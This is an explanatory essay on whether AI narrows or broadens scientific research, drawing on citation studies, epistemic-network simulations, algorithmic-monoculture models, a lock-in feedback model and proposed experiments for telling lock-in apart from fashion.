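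knowledge extent = the largest distance between any *pᵢ* and *c*.

Median knowledge extent, a measure of how much ground a set of papers covers, was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A set's knowledge extent depends on its single most outlying paper, but AI papers were also less evenly spread by a second measure, entropy. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were working on a popular problem without building on each other's results.

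Hao and colleagues think the main cause is the availability of data. AI methods work best where there are plenty of examples to learn from, so scientists who use them concentrate in data-rich areas. A topic's popularity and funding explained almost none of the pattern.

This result provides little evidence about chatbots. Hao and colleagues divide their period into conventional machine learning (1980–2014), deep learning (2015–2022) and generative AI (from 2023), so most of it came before scientists had ChatGPT. The most common methods included tools for classifying images and finding patterns in measurements. The early results for generative AI are in the same direction, but Hao and colleagues wouldn't normally count a biologist who only polishes a paper with a chatbot as an AI user.

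The 4.63% is also a difference between two groups of papers, so science as a whole may not have narrowed by that much, or at all. Imagine a field that publishes 900 papers a year on popular topics and 100 on neglected ones. If AI adds 900 more papers on popular topics, the neglected share falls from 10% to about 5%, but scientists still publish 100 papers on neglected topics. If AI instead leads half the scientists who write those 100 papers to switch to popular topics, only 50 remain. The field loses evidence only in the second case, though the extra papers in the first could still make the neglected ones harder to find in search results.

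*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 and likewise found that AI-based research was more concentrated in a few topics. Its classifier separated papers that used AI as a method from those that only mentioned it. Both studies used the OpenAlex catalog, so they may share some of its errors.

### Topics since ChatGPT

Studies of recent papers give little evidence that language models have narrowed science so far. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much the scientific terms in randomly chosen pairs of papers differed. In physics and mathematics, the average difference stayed practically flat from 2015 to 2025. In computer science it declined steadily, but the decline began well before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

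Biomedical papers became more alike after 2022, largely because many journals had begun adding standard text about licenses, data and authors' contributions. Most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when researchers removed 105 of these stock phrases.

Their measure, the average distance between pairs of papers, could make real narrowing look trivial. Two random papers share a topic 1% of the time if there are 100 equally popular topics, and 2% if there are 50. If the distance is 1 between papers on different topics and 0.9 between papers on the same topic, losing half the topics lowers the average only from 0.999 to 0.998. The researchers sampled enough pairs to detect a change this small, but a little leftover stock text could produce or hide it.

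Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found signs of broadening among 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022 and well above the earlier trend. The papers also became more evenly spread across more than 3,000 topics in the major fields, which suggests that the scientists were not all moving into the same fashionable area.

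Authors whose papers showed strong signs of AI already worked across more fields than other authors before 2023, and the gap widened afterward. Zheng and colleagues therefore don't conclude that AI caused the change. Moving into a new field also isn't always real exploration, since someone who uses a template to link one public dataset to a different disease each month would also seem to explore widely.

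### Why early agreement can be dangerous

Philosophers of science have used simple models to study when disagreement helps a community find the truth. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods, test the one that currently seems better and share results with their contacts. Well-connected communities settled on a method faster but were more likely to choose the worse one.

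A small example shows why. An old treatment is known to cure 50% of patients. A new one cures 60%, but nobody knows that yet. Five laboratories each try the new treatment on ten patients and cure 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6 of them. Each laboratory drops it if it cured fewer than half of its patients.

If the laboratories share all their results, they all see 24 cures in 50 patients, or 48%, and all give up. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If each sees only its own results, two give up and three continue, and later results from those three can persuade the other two to resume. The chance that all five give up after the first round is 5.7% with full sharing and about 1 in 8,000 with no sharing. But isolation has a drawback, because a laboratory that wrongly gives up needs the others' results to discover its mistake.

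*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) describes how most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large 1954 study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs. Decades passed before others showed that bacteria often do cause ulcers. Zollman's simulations suggest that disagreement should last long enough for good tests, but not forever. Stubborn scientists can sustain disagreement even in a well-connected community, but too much stubbornness in a poorly connected one prevents agreement.

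Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that limited communication helps only under a narrow range of conditions, such as few scientists, small studies and methods that differ only slightly. Otherwise, sharing more is faster and just as reliable. In the example above, if each laboratory treated 100 patients, the chance that full sharing would make them all give up would be below 1 in 100,000.

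AI could make a scientific community act as if it were more connected than it is. Scientists who never talk to each other may still favor the same hypothesis if they ask similar AI models which one looks promising. Zollman's models suggest that this matters most where studies are small and outside checks are slow, and much less in mathematics, where a single valid proof can overturn a consensus.

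### When everyone uses the same algorithm

A more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse if everyone adopts it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate using either its own ranking or a shared algorithm's. The algorithm's ranking is more accurate than either firm's own, but when both firms use it, they share its mistakes.

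The same can happen to research funders. Two funders can each fund one proposal from a pool that contains one outstanding idea. Each funder's own panel has a 45% chance of ranking that idea first, independently of the other panel. A shared algorithm ranks it first 60% of the time and second only 6% of the time, because when the algorithm undervalues the idea, it usually ranks it far down. The table follows from these assumptions, apart from rounding.

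| How the funders choose | Chance that each one funds the idea | Chance that either one does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own panels | 35% | 70% |
| One uses the algorithm and the other a panel | 46.5% (algorithm), 31.5% (panel) | 78% |
| Both use the algorithm | 33% | 66% |

Each funder does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. The idea then has a lower chance of being funded than if both had used panels. The best result comes when one funder uses the algorithm and the other uses a panel, which is an argument for adding an AI reviewer to human reviewers instead of replacing them.

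The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models. The funding example also depends on the algorithm ranking the idea too low for either funder to find whenever it misjudges the idea. If the algorithm ranked the idea second in 20% of cases, two funders using it would find the idea 80% of the time.

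### How a false belief could lock in

Lock-in occurs when a belief persists, regardless of new evidence, because the system keeps feeding it back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this could happen between one AI system and its users. In the model, everyone estimates the same unknown quantity, and each user regularly makes new measurements. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and tells everyone the result. Users then add its answer to their own evidence with a weight λ₂.

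The users' mistake is to treat the answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. With *N* − 1 users, each trip around the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If the product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the evidence never outweighs early errors and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If it is below 1, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, the product is 1.21 when both weights are 0.11 and 0.81 when both are 0.09. The same threshold of 1 applies to *k*(1 − *c*), the number of new published copies of a false claim.

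This makes lock-in look almost inevitable with millions of users, but only if the AI adds up their confidence. If it averages their beliefs, each of 100 users has a weight of 0.01 and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI's answer more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking could counteract the loop.

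They also looked for the effect in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though it rose in other cases. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. Users' messages also don't directly measure what they believe.

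### How AI could broaden research

AI can also make neglected subjects easier to study. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, including many that nobody had determined in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins previously without a known structure then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. The increase fits Hao's explanation, because an AI system that supplies missing data removes one reason for researchers to crowd into data-rich areas.

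AI's effect on what scientists study may depend on how capable it is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between existing pieces of knowledge. In these models, moderately capable AI makes familiar problems easier to study, so scientists do more incremental work. They move toward more novel research only when AI is sufficiently capable. Studies of older systems could therefore be a poor guide to the effects of later ones.

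In mathematics, AI now produces results as well as ideas. OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems. When Jenne and colleagues gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures, the models produced 55 proposed proofs and 70 proposed counterexamples. The proofs count against the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which would limit it to problems that a single example can settle.

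AI could also help with problems that few people have noticed, because trying a problem now takes much less effort. A company that gives its model thousands of problems can include some that no mathematician would have spent a year on.

AI reviewers could also keep new ideas from being published. Văduva and colleagues warn that these reviewers favor conventional work, but they don't test the claim, and in the simulated conference only papers about AI's failures and risks received lower scores. Journals could guard against such a bias by having AI reviewers score soundness and unusualness separately and reserving some places for papers that score well on both. A person would still need to check the unusualness score, since poor judgment of novelty was the most common complaint about AI reviews at AAAI-26.

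Another option comes from research funding, where Denmark's Villum Foundation has let each reviewer guarantee a grant to one application, even if the other reviewers dislike it. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of seeing the value of an unusual paper, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Five copies of a model that always agree would still have only a 20% chance. The rule also gives a bad paper five chances to be chosen, so it works best if someone then checks the chosen papers.

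### Telling lock-in from fashion

Scientists crowded into popular topics long before AI, often for good reasons such as a new instrument or a surprising result. Unlike a fashion, which fades when the results disappoint, a locked-in belief persists, so to tell them apart researchers would have to look at what happens after strong contrary evidence appears.

Researchers could start by measuring how quickly supporting citations decline after large replications contradict a claim. They would need a baseline from claims overturned before 2022, because the β-amyloid belief survived contrary evidence without AI. If support now declines more slowly, especially among authors who rely heavily on AI, lock-in becomes more plausible. If it declines faster, AI may be helping corrections spread.

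An experiment could test whether AI keeps scientists working on a topic. The developer of an AI research assistant could pair equally promising topics and randomly choose which one in each pair to suggest to scientists who agree to take part. Researchers would then count the papers on each topic, train one model with those papers and another without them, and see whether the first recommends the suggested topics more often. If those topics kept gaining papers over several rounds, even after their main claims failed to replicate, ordinary fashion would be a poor explanation, because the developer picked them at random.
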